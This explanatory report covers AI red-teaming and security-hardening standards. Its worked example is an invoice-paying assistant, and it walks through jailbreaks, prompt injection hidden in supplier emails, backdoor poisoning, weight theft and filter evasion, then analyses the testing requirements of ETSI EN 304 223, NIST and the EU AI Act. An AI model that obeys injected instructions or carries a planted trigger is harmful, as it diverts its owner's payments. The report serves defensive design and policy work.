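# Security hardening and red-teaming of deployed AI systems: what a standard can require and what a test can show

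## What red-teaming is and how it differs from other tests

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs play the attacker and try to make a system fail. The method comes from military exercises. Computer-security teams adopted it, and AI companies now apply it to language models and the products that contain them. It is used alongside security hardening, which means changing a system to reduce the ways someone can attack it or the damage a successful attack can do. Engineers harden the system, a red team tries to break it, and the engineers fix the weaknesses the red team finds.

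Governments, standards bodies and customers increasingly ask for both security hardening and red-teaming because they want to know whether a system will withstand a determined attacker. This is hard to determine largely because a deployed AI system includes the model and the prompts, filters, tools, permissions, data and infrastructure that a company uses to deploy it. An attacker can target any of these, for example by stealing a password file without touching the model.

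### An assistant that pays invoices

A mid-sized company might have an AI assistant handle its accounts mailbox. The assistant reads incoming mail, opens the attached invoices, compares them with the company's orders and pays the ones that match. It can pay up to €2,000 on its own, but a clerk has to approve anything larger.

Its parts are these:

- a language model, which a developer trained on web text and then fine-tuned (trained further) on the company's old correspondence
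- a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the company places ahead of every message
- a filter on incoming mail and another on whatever the model writes
- a searchable store of past mail, orders and suppliers' bank details
- tools that send mail, edit a supplier's record and order a payment
- permissions, such as the €2,000 limit
- servers, passwords and logs

Harguess and Ward (2025), in *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, recommend starting any security assessment with an inventory of the system's components, which they call an AI bill of materials. The inventory can reveal problems before anyone attacks the system, such as a software library with known vulnerabilities or training data from an unchecked source.

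Anyone who knows the mailbox address can send text to the model, so the first likely attackers to consider are people who can email it, such as a fraudster posing as a supplier or a real supplier trying to get paid twice. A clerk with a grudge has better access than either. More remote attackers include a thief who wants the model itself and a saboteur who tampers with training data long before the company buys the model.

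*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers' goals into four categories. An attacker may want to stop the system from working, make it serve the attacker's ends instead of its owner's, obtain private information, or lift the restrictions on what the system will produce.

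When a model answers by searching a data store, an attacker can sometimes get private information from it, such as database rows or the text of a PDF, just by asking. The system prompt can leak in the same way. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small set of fixed queries, such as a request to repeat every sentence of the conversation, recovered more than 60% of prompts for some pairings of model and dataset.

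The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, are valuable in themselves. A thief can copy the file from a server in a conventional break-in, or send many queries from outside and train a replica on the answers. Harguess and Ward suggest trying the second attack wherever the interface doesn't limit the number of queries. It is less clear how much of the original an attacker can recover through queries alone. One attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe recovered only the internal dimensions and a single layer of commercial models.

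Poisoning happens earlier, when the model is trained. Developers scrape training text from the web, and the publisher of a dataset may supply only a list of web addresses. An attacker who buys some of the domains on that list can replace the pages with his own. He may want to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears. In the accounts mailbox, that phrase in a subject line might cause the assistant to treat any invoice as approved. Vassilev and colleagues point to research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and safety training, so the company could not count on its own training to remove one.

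Filters are also targets for attack. Many are language models themselves, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Forbidden output and hijacked actions need a closer look, because they account for most of what people mean by attacking an AI system.

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A safeguard is any measure against misuse or attack, such as refusal training, a filter or a limit on permissions. Suppose the company has told the assistant to discuss only accounts. A clerk asks for a pancake recipe and the assistant declines. The clerk then asks for a sample invoice from a pancake house, with every ingredient itemised by weight and the cooking method under "delivery notes". The assistant writes the invoice, which contains the recipe.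 The request creates a conflict between the model's training to be helpful with invoices and its instruction to stay on topic, which Vassilev and colleagues list as "competing objectives". Their other type of manual jailbreak disguises the request, through a cipher or an uncommon language, so that the model can still interpret it but its safety training never covered anything similar.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model reads, such as an email or web page, to make it act against its user's interests. Suppose a supplier's message contains a line in white text on a white background, telling any AI that summarises the message to end with the word "pineapple". A clerk asks the company's assistant for a summary, and it ends with "pineapple". The word is harmless, but it shows that the sender can give the assistant instructions, and another hidden line could tell it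 to include a new bank account for payments.

A language model receives its instructions and its data as a single run of text, with no reliable marker separating the two. Vassilev and colleagues compare this structural weakness to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

Harguess and Ward treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as one tactic, while Vassilev and colleagues count some attacks by the user as prompt injection and call the third-party kind "indirect". Using "prompt injection" only for third-party attacks is more useful for security because it separates jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, from attacks in which the user is usually the victim.

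### Red-teaming beside other tests

Companies run several kinds of test on AI systems and do not always label them carefully. The tests differ in who acts, what the testers fix in advance, and what a good result means.

| Test | Who acts | Fixed in advance | A good result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise | People or programs that play the attacker | The goal, the limits and the time; the attacks stay open | The team did not reach its goal with the time and access it had |
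| Penetration test | Security specialists | The component and the permitted techniques | The testers found no way through that component |
| Benchmark | A program that runs a set of questions | The questions and the scoring | A high score, comparable with other systems |
| Capability evaluation | Evaluators who help the system do its best | The tasks, often with a threshold | A true picture of what the system can do; for a dangerous skill, a low score despite real effort |
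| Audit | An auditor with access to records and staff | Written criteria | Practice matches the criteria |

Penetration testing is the kind of test most similar to red-teaming. In NIST's *penetration testing* glossary entry, assessors "attempt to circumvent or defeat the security features of a system", typically under specific constraints. The US government's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in part on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* page, lists those constraints as time, resources and skills. In NIST's *red team exercise* entry, the target is wider and covers the organisation's missions and business processes, under real-world conditions. The catalogue's text on these exercises, copied on ATO Pathways, includes attacks on people by email, by telephone and by looking over someone's shoulder.

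Harguess and Ward make the same distinction by ordering three kinds of test from shallowest to deepest. A vulnerability assessment scans broadly for known flaws without exploiting them. Next is a penetration test, usually run on a copy of the system. The deepest is a full red-team engagement, often covert, in which the team pursues one objective using any technique a real attacker might use, within legal and ethical limits.

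For the accounts assistant, a vulnerability assessment would identify an outdated library. In a penetration test, testers would spend two weeks trying to get a malicious attachment past the mail filter. A red team's goal would be to get one euro into an account it controls, and it might do this by phoning the clerk. It would also learn whether anyone at the company noticed.

Red-teaming is harder to distinguish from a benchmark when it is automated. Vassilev and colleagues describe automated red-teaming in which one model writes attacks against a target model and a third model judges whether they worked. This is red-teaming, although no human takes part, because the attacking model revises its attempts in response to the judgements. If someone saves the successful prompts and replays them against next year's model, that is a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks written before the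 defence was seen. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) examines a number of datasets that package adversarial testing for reuse, including one from the AI company Anthropic with about 38,000 comparisons made by people. Such datasets are useful for comparing models, but their attacks cannot change when the defence does, so they are not adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test.

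A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Evaluators who want to know whether a model can write convincing fraud letters may switch off its refusals, because refusals would hide the skill. A red team leaves them on and tries to get around them. The two results are useful together, because a jailbreak matters more when the model can do something dangerous.

An auditor checks whether the €2,000 limit is written down, whether the software enforces it and whether the logs show a clerk's approval for every larger payment. She may also read the red team's report, but she might never attack the assistant herself.

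### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* recounts that red teams in military war-gaming challenged their own side's plans by "thinking like the enemy". In computer security, red teams came to simulate break-ins. NIST's definition still sounds military, describing a red team as a group authorized to emulate a potential adversary's attacks so that the defenders, the blue team, can learn what works.

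AI companies adopted red-teaming quickly. OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). When ChatGPT came out that November, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

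The term "red-teaming" broadened when it was applied to AI. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming broadly as "a structured testing effort" to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. It added that dedicated red teams "most often" do this with adversarial methods, and gave harmful or discriminatory outputs as its first example of a flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed that this definition extended well beyond security and did not strictly require an attack. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) said that in AI, the term had come to include any program that lets users find out which prompts produce bad outputs.

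President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), but part of its definition survives in NIST's entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*. The entry repeats the definition's opening sentence, which it takes from a guide to secure software development, but omits the sentence about adversarial methods. Read literally, the remaining text does not mention an adversary, so ordinary bug-hunting would satisfy it.

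So "red-teaming" now covers two activities, and practitioners interviewed in *Organization Matters* (2025) describe both. One speaks of simulating hackers to find problems in networks and systems, while another compares the work to content moderation done in advance. Official and industry definitions tend to merge the two. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party evaluation of safety and security, which would exclude a company's own red team. The manual from OWASP, a software-security community, adds robustness.

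The activities have different standards of success. Someone looking for harmful output wants to see what *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls the entire "harm surface", while an attacker needs only one way in. The frequency of a failure also matters differently. The company may tolerate an insulting reply from the accounts assistant once in 50,000 messages, but if one message in 50,000 gets a false invoice paid, a fraudster who finds that message will send it again.

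### Whether AI red-teaming belongs to computer security

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red-teaming should return to its roots in security. They call it a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming, as testing cloud services once was. Their main reason is that attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, and most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. Red teams are defined by imitating attackers, and a team that tests only the model or only the software around it no longer does so.

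A fraudster targeting the accounts assistant, for example, could spend a month wording a prompt injection, or he could discover that the tool for editing supplier records accepts requests from any machine on the office network, which would let him bypass the model.

Sinha and colleagues cite an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming as evidence that the two professions work separately. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported agreeing terms with the host beforehand, scanning the system or exploiting conventional software. Corporate red teams publish little of what they do, so the gap may be narrower in practice than in the published papers, though it probably still exists.

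Security teams and AI specialists can learn from each other. Security teams work under written rules of engagement and have established tools and routines for disclosing flaws. AI has lacked such routines, and at least one known flaw has recurred as a result. Researchers told OpenAI about a flaw that let them extract training data, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. AI specialists know about failures that nobody can fix with a few lines of code. Sinha and colleagues note that security has faced this problem before with Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that has no general cure. The industry blocks known exploits, makes attacks harder and puts further defences around the vulnerable part. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI models.

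Opponents of the merger argue that AI systems are fundamentally different from software. They want separate disclosure centres and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) for AI, and fear that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not observe this distinction, and that parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination.

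The reply seems right for a system that can move money, but it is weaker where there is no attacker. If the assistant writes more curtly to suppliers with foreign names, nobody has exploited a weakest link, and a security team could finish its work without seeing the problem. Sinha and colleagues accept that AI brings social harms of this sort, and would have the team consult psychologists, sociologists or other specialists when its goals include looking for them. The team would get that expertise only if someone had already set that goal.

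## What a security hardening standard demands

A hardening standard sets out what a company must do to make its system harder to attack and to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in 2025. The standard, usually called EN 304 223, covers deployed AI systems that contain deep neural networks, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research.

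ETSI first published the text in April 2025 as a technical specification and adopted it as a European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. A European standard is voluntary until a law or a contract refers to it. Contracts are likely to refer to this one, because it recommends that anyone who follows it make sure their outside providers do too.

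### Thirteen principles and who has to follow them

The standard has 13 principles across five phases of a system's life. For most principles, ETSI names the groups with primary responsibility.

| Phase | Principle | Mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Operators, developers, data custodians |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as function | Operators, developers |
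| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
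| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected entities | Not stated; the provisions mostly address operators |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations | Developers, operators |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, operators |

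Under ETSI's definitions, a developer creates or adapts a model or system, a system operator deploys or maintains one, and a data custodian controls who may use the data and keeps it intact. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

The company with the accounts assistant is an operator because it runs the assistant, and a data custodian because it controls the stored mail and bank details. It is probably also a developer, even though it did not train the model, because writing the system prompt and connecting the filters and tools amounts to adapting a system. A firm that thinks of itself as a customer of AI could easily miss this role and the many duties that come with it.

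The clerks are end-users. The standard mostly protects them, but it also gives them one duty, to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access. The suppliers are harder to classify. They seem to be "affected entities", but ETSI defines these as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, and a supplier waiting to be paid is directly affected. This looks like a drafting slip. It matters little, because the only provision about affected entities recommends supporting them during and after an incident.

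### What the provisions do

The 13 principles contain 72 numbered provisions, arranged in life-cycle order. This order separates related measures, so grouping them by purpose makes it easier to see how they would hinder an attacker.

Several provisions limit what a system can do. Its permissions on other systems have to be no wider than its function requires, and someone has to assess the risk those permissions create. Developers also have to manage the risk from unneeded functions. ETSI's example is a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. Developing and tuning models have to happen in separate environments, and technical controls have to enforce the separation.

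A second group protects assets and interfaces. It starts with an inventory of assets and their connections, much like the AI bill of materials that Harguess and Ward recommend. Developers, operators and custodians have to track versions, check and clean incoming data, and guard training data against unauthorised access. A developer that offers outside customers a programming interface (API) to its model has to add controls against attacks through that interface. ETSI suggests limiting the rate of queries, which would slow anyone trying to copy the model by collecting its answers.

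The supply-chain provisions require a company to assess an external component's AI-specific risks before using it, and to re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use. An operator that chooses a poorly documented component must justify the choice in writing, for example by showing that there was no other supplier, and add controls to compensate. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files, for the model components they share. If a recipient computes a different hash, the file has changed.

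ETSI's requirement for poisoned web data is weaker. It notes that developers are likely to discover the poisoning only after training, "if at all", so it requires them to record where public training data came from and how they used it. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a page's address, and the date and time of collection. The record lets a developer who hears about a poisoned page check whether the model trained on it, but doesn't keep the page out of the training data.

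Operators have to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents. Developers have to keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts.

Developers and operators also have to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, the kind of routine that Sinha and colleagues found lacking in AI. When a developer finds a threat it cannot resolve, it has to tell the operators, who have to tell the end-users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so, read literally, the provision means the operator should warn every clerk who uses the accounts assistant that an incoming email might hijack it.

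Other provisions require developers and operators to write, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan. Developers must also supply patches "where possible" and have contingency plans for when no patch exists. That exception matters more for AI than for ordinary software, because retraining a model may not remove a weakness.

### "Shall" and "should"

Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A company can ignore every "should" and still claim to meet the standard, so a buyer can rely only on the "shall" provisions.

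Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and are requirements, while 23 contain only a "should" and are recommendations. All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements, but four of the six on testing and three of the four on monitoring are recommendations. For instance, the standard requires an operator to keep logs but only recommends reading them to detect a breach.

Developers must make sure that everything they release has been "tested as part of a security assessment process" (provision 5.2.5-1), and operators must test before deployment. Using independent testers with relevant skills is only recommended (5.2.5-2.1). The provisions do not mention red-teaming or penetration testing, and they set no length, budget or method for a test. The developers of the accounts assistant could run a static test of 200 known attacks in an afternoon, and it would be hard to argue that they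 had broken a rule.

Provision 5.4.1-2 also only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. Operators must tell end-users before they update a model, but the standard arguably doesn't require anyone to re-test it. On a strict reading, 5.2.5-1 already covers updates because an updated model is itself a release. But that reading would leave 5.4.1-2 with no purpose, and a company could use this argument to avoid paying for another test.

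Threat modelling, working out in advance who might attack a system and how, has the same weakness. The standard requires developers and operators to analyse threats to their systems but only recommends that they cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, which is odd for a standard on AI security.

There may be good reasons for this leniency. Testers who understand both security and language models are probably scarce and expensive, and the standard has to suit small firms too. ETSI planned a companion document for small firms, with case studies from different deployment environments, according to Help Net Security's *13 core principles to strengthen AI cybersecurity* (2025). ETSI published its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128) in May 2025. The standard refers readers to the guide for implementation examples but doesn't require them to follow it.

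### Requirements on process, design and outcome

Provision 5.1.2-2 comes closest to what a customer wants to know. It requires developers and operators to design and implement AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. That includes every jailbreak and prompt injection, regardless of who writes it or how long it takes. The provision has no attacker model, which would state the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, skill, budget and time. It also sets no maximum attack success rate, the share of attempts that may succeed before a system fails the requirement.

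In provision 5.1.3-4, ETSI asks readers to recognise that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after they apply controls. Another provision lets operators weigh controls against their cost and the company's tolerance for risk.

Suppose a red team sends the accounts assistant 400 emails with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows the instructions in only the last one. If "withstand" means that every attack must fail, the company has broken 5.1.2-2. But the company could reply that this is the remaining risk it had to expect under 5.1.3-4, and an assessor could defend either verdict.

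The word "design" may mean that the company only has to design its system with attacks in mind, and can show this with its filters, its permission limits and the reasoning behind them. This is probably the only reading that anyone could comply with, though it means the company promises an effort to resist attacks rather than a particular result. ETSI may settle the question in TS 104 216, a companion document on assessing conformity. That document was still in development in January 2026, according to a notice on WiredGov, a site that carries UK public-sector announcements.

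Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for the standard, claimed that the work behind it entitles organisations to "full confidence" in the security of AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. The committee's own provision on remaining risk does not support that claim.

Much of the confusion disappears if one asks what each requirement is about.

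A process requirement covers what an organisation does, such as training staff, modelling threats or testing before release. An auditor can check it from records and interviews without examining the system. Most of EN 304 223 consists of process requirements.

A design requirement specifies a property of the system that an engineer can inspect, such as permissions no wider than the function needs or a training environment separate from the live one. The inspector needs access to the system but doesn't have to attack it.

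An outcome requirement specifies what must or must not happen under attack, so it needs to define an attacker, a rule for success and a threshold. For the accounts assistant, one might be that a skilled team must not get any money into an unapproved bank account if it has ten working days, can only send email to the accounts address and does not know the system prompt. A red team could test that. Provision 5.1.2-2 is worded as an outcome requirement but does not define an attacker, a rule for success or a threshold.

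Process requirements suit any kind of system and don't go out of date when someone invents a new attack, and two auditors will usually agree on whether a company has met them. But a company can meet them all and still deploy an assistant that follows instructions hidden in a document as white text. Outcome requirements would catch that assistant, but a threshold that suits an invoice assistant may be far too lax for a hospital's, and it may be out of date within a year. A committee writing for both could hardly have picked one threshold, though with little extra work it could have required each company to state which attackers its system should withstand and how the company would know that it does.

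Design requirements deserve more attention than they get. If the assistant has no permission to change a bank account, no email can get it to change one. That protection still depends on the software that enforces the permission, but engineers have decades of experience with such software.

### The UK code and the American drafts

EN 304 223 is based on the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice on AI Cyber Security and on guidelines for secure AI development from the British and American cyber agencies, according to the notice on WiredGov. The government consulted internationally on the code in 2024. The standard's definition of end-users still refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects of others. The notice also announced that the UK would soon update its code to match the standard. After that, a British company that meets the standard should have little left to do under the code.

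The guidelines date from 2023, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) hosts a copy. They are mainly for providers who build on a model that an organisation hosts or who reach one through an external interface, as many companies that deploy an assistant do.

In the United States, NIST has two relevant projects, and neither has produced a finished text. The first adapts SP 800-53, the government's catalogue of security controls, through overlays, which select controls and adjust them for one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes five overlays, for assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers.

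NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and added an annotated outline of one overlay, for predictive AI, in January 2026 (*SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, 2026). The accounts assistant would probably need the single-agent overlay because it can act on its own, but the project page listed no draft of that overlay by late October. The latest news on the page was that the project for "securing AI systems" had become one for "super intelligence systems" on 20 October, because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

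When the overlays appear, they could be more exact than EN 304 223, because the catalogue already has controls for penetration testing and red-team exercises and an overlay could require either by name. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes a mapping for developers from the catalogue to NIST's guidance on secure development and on the misuse of powerful models, but lists those resources as "pending".

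NIST's second project is a profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to a particular field. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as an "initial preliminary draft" on 16 December 2025 and was open for comment until 30 January 2026. NIST does not appear to have issued the public draft that comes next. The profile covers the use of AI to improve cybersecurity as well as hardening. Inside Privacy's *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence* explains that one of the profile's three focus areas, "Secure", concerns organisations that bring an AI system into their own environment, such as a customer-service department.

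The profile follows the framework's list of "outcomes", which are things an organisation has achieved, such as having identified and recorded the vulnerabilities in its assets. The word can mislead, because these are process requirements in the terms used above. A buyer cannot tell from them how often an attack on the system will succeed.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is law, and its Article 15(5) reads more like an outcome requirement than anything in the American drafts. It requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, with technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Like 5.1.2-2, it does not specify how resilient a system has to be or against whom, but under the Act a regulator may have to decide.

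Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, write them at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. A system built to the cited standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. EN 304 223 does not have this status, so following it gives a company no such presumption under Article 15.

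The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It groups measures by type of attack (data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws), then by whether they prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control the attack. The clause on threats to generative AI, including language models, is about a page long.

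Its chapter on testing has headings for attacker knowledge assumptions, red-team testing, acceptance criteria, and the points in a system's life that trigger a test, all of which EN 304 223 lacks. If the acceptance criteria set thresholds, Europe will have outcome requirements for the security of AI, but if they let each provider choose its own threshold, a provider with a weak system can choose a low one. The introduction suggests some flexibility, since a provider may use another measure and justify it in its documentation where a technique is not reasonably attainable. According to the introduction, the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

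Unlike EN 304 223, the draft standard prEN 18282 leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. The fraudster who reaches the supplier-records tool over the office network never touches the model, so his attack would probably count as conventional and fall outside the draft. EN 304 223 covers it, since developers and operators have to evaluate their access controls and identify measures to secure their interfaces. A buyer who saw only a certificate for the draft standard might not realize that it probably excludes this kind of attack.

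Article 15(5) is about "unauthorised third parties", but an insider, such as a clerk with a grudge, is an authorised user. The draft defines "direct prompt injection", in which an attacker types instructions straight into the system, and this overlaps with what this report calls a jailbreak. But the definition leaves unclear whether the attacker can be someone with a company login. This ambiguity is serious for a bank or a hospital, where insiders can do a lot of harm.

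The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed and will not move again just because a standard is missing.

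Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that EN 18286 is the only harmonised standard for the Act published in the Official Journal so far, and that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The standard covers quality management, which is almost entirely a matter of process.

The cybersecurity draft went out for enquiry in May 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German listing, gives 15 July as the last day for public comment. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the finished standard on 12 January 2027, and the Commission's review would follow. Even on this schedule, providers in the listed areas would have less than eleven months between publication and the date Article 15 applies to them.

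To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the final formal vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then addressed only in the next version. This is sensible given the deadlines, but a weakness spotted in the summer of 2026 could remain in the first edition. Companies that want help sooner can use AESIA's *Cybersecurity guideline*, in which Spain's AI supervisor matches the Act's cybersecurity requirements with applicable measures.

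These requirements probably don't apply to the accounts assistant, because paying invoices is not one of the listed high-risk areas. That could change if the company also used the assistant to rate the creditworthiness of self-employed suppliers. Companies could still apply the draft standard to systems outside the high-risk category, but they wouldn't have to.

### The accounts assistant under EN 304 223

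If the company adopted EN 304 223, or a large customer insisted on it, the assistant's design would have to change in several places.

- The assistant would lose its power to change suppliers' bank details. Paying an invoice doesn't require changing where the money goes. The assistant could put a request in a queue, and a clerk would phone the supplier and make the change.
- The tool for editing supplier records would accept requests only from named accounts, and no longer from every machine in the office.
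- The payment limit would need a second look. A fraudster who gets ten false invoices of €1,900 past the assistant takes €19,000 without any clerk's approval. The standard does not mention daily caps, but a risk assessment that overlooked this would be hard to defend.
- The approval screen would show the bank account on file beside the one on the invoice. Where human oversight is a risk control, the company has to build and verify technical measures that make it work. A clerk who reads only the assistant's own summary is relying on text that an attacker may have influenced.
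- The mail filter would strip hidden text before the model reads a message, since the company has to check and clean inputs. This would stop the white-on-white instruction, though not one in plain black type.
- The software would record every message the assistant reads, every tool it uses and every payment it orders, along with changes to the system prompt.
- The company would test the model itself before putting it to use, and compare the file's hash with the one the developer published.
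- The clerks would get a way to switch the assistant off and pay invoices by hand. The company would need a tested recovery plan, and a clean copy of the supplier records would be a sensible part of it, although the ability to restore "a known good state" is only a recommendation.

One provision allows training data from non-public sources to be present only in the training and development environments. The developer fine-tuned this model on the company's old correspondence, and the live assistant searches a store of past mail that presumably contains some of the same messages. Read literally, the provision forbids this overlap. The company could fine-tune on other data, or argue that the store holds operating data that happens to be identical to the training data. ETSI probably wanted to stop private training sets from leaking and did not have this case in mind.

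After these changes, a supplier's email could still cause the model to attempt to redirect a payment, but the model could no longer redirect it alone, because the permission is gone and a clerk would see the request. Some designs try to prevent such attempts by keeping instructions apart from data, but EN 304 223 does not require them.

Even this depends on how the company describes the assistant's job, because permissions have to match what the job requires. If the manager writes that the assistant "keeps supplier records up to date", editing bank details is part of the job and the assistant can keep that permission, provided that someone has assessed the risk.

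## Which attackers a system is meant to withstand

ETSI requires AI systems to withstand attacks but does not specify the attacker. An accounts assistant that is secure against one attacker may be vulnerable to another.

Suppose the company has made every change that EN 304 223 calls for. A bored clerk spends his lunch break trying to get the assistant to approve an invoice for a personal purchase. He uses a few tricks he found online and gives up when none of them works.

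A fraud gang is more patient. It registers as a supplier of printer paper, delivers real paper for two months, and learns which invoices the assistant pays without involving a clerk. Then it sends false invoices for €1,900 each. Whether it succeeds depends on details such as a daily cap on payments.

A foreign intelligence service wants to know who supplies the company, rather than to steal money, because one of the company's customers builds submarines. It may recruit someone who administers the servers and never write to the assistant. The company could reasonably claim to be secure against the clerk and, with some work, against the gang, but it probably can't keep out the intelligence service for any amount it would be willing to spend.

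### The parts of an attacker model

An attacker model makes such a claim exact. Here is one for each of the three attackers, with a row for the number of accounts each can open.

| | Bored clerk | Fraud gang | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A laugh | Money in its own account | The supplier list, unnoticed |
| Knowledge | What the screen shows | What it learns from trial invoices | Possibly the whole design |
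| Access | A login | An email address | Email, the network, perhaps an employee |
| Skill | Tricks from the web | Experienced in fraud | Specialists in every relevant field |
| Money | None | Tens of thousands of euros | Millions |
| Time | A lunch break | Months | Years |
| Accounts | One | Dozens of invented suppliers | As many as it needs |

Attackers have different degrees of access to the model itself. An attacker who sees only its answers has to guess at a prompt, read the answer and guess again. Some interfaces also report output probabilities, meaning how likely the model was to produce each word. An attacker can then change one word of his prompt and see that the chance of an answer beginning "Certainly" has risen from 0.1% to 0.3%, even though the model still refuses. By keeping that change and trying another, he can improve a failed attack in small steps.

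An attacker with the full weights can calculate which changes to a prompt will help most. He can also retrain his copy until it no longer refuses anything. He does all of this on his own computers, where the defender has no logs.

Attackers often have more access than they seem to. A gang may be able to reach a company's AI assistant only by email, but if the company built the assistant on a model that anyone can download, the gang can get the original weights too. If the company's mail filter is a commercial product, the gang can buy it and test messages until one gets through. An attacker model should therefore list what the attacker can practise on as well as what he can reach.

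The number of accounts an attacker controls matters because many defences work per account. With 500 accounts, an attacker can make 50,000 queries a day under a limit of 100 per account.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic answer to how much a defender should assume the attacker knows comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, a short secret that the users can easily change, has to stay hidden. Designs leak sooner or later, and replacing a cipher takes far longer than replacing a key.

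Applied to an AI filter, the principle means assuming that the attacker has read its code and knows what it blocks. This is reasonable because employees leave, vendors sell the same filter to many customers, and anyone who can send enough messages can work out much of what a filter blocks. System prompts also leak, as the extraction experiment cited by Vassilev and colleagues showed. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, makes a similar assumption in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its report on protecting models from theft. It advises that a company defending against serious criminals must allow for attackers who have spent more time studying the system than its developers have.

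The argument against applying this principle to filters is that a filter has no key. An attacker who knows everything about a good cipher except the key still faces more possible keys than he could ever try, whereas an attacker with a copy of a filter can run a million messages through it overnight and send only the one that passes. Applied strictly, the principle may require a filter that nobody knows how to build. Secrecy also takes little effort, and it forces the attacker to experiment on the live system, where the company can spot him and block his account.

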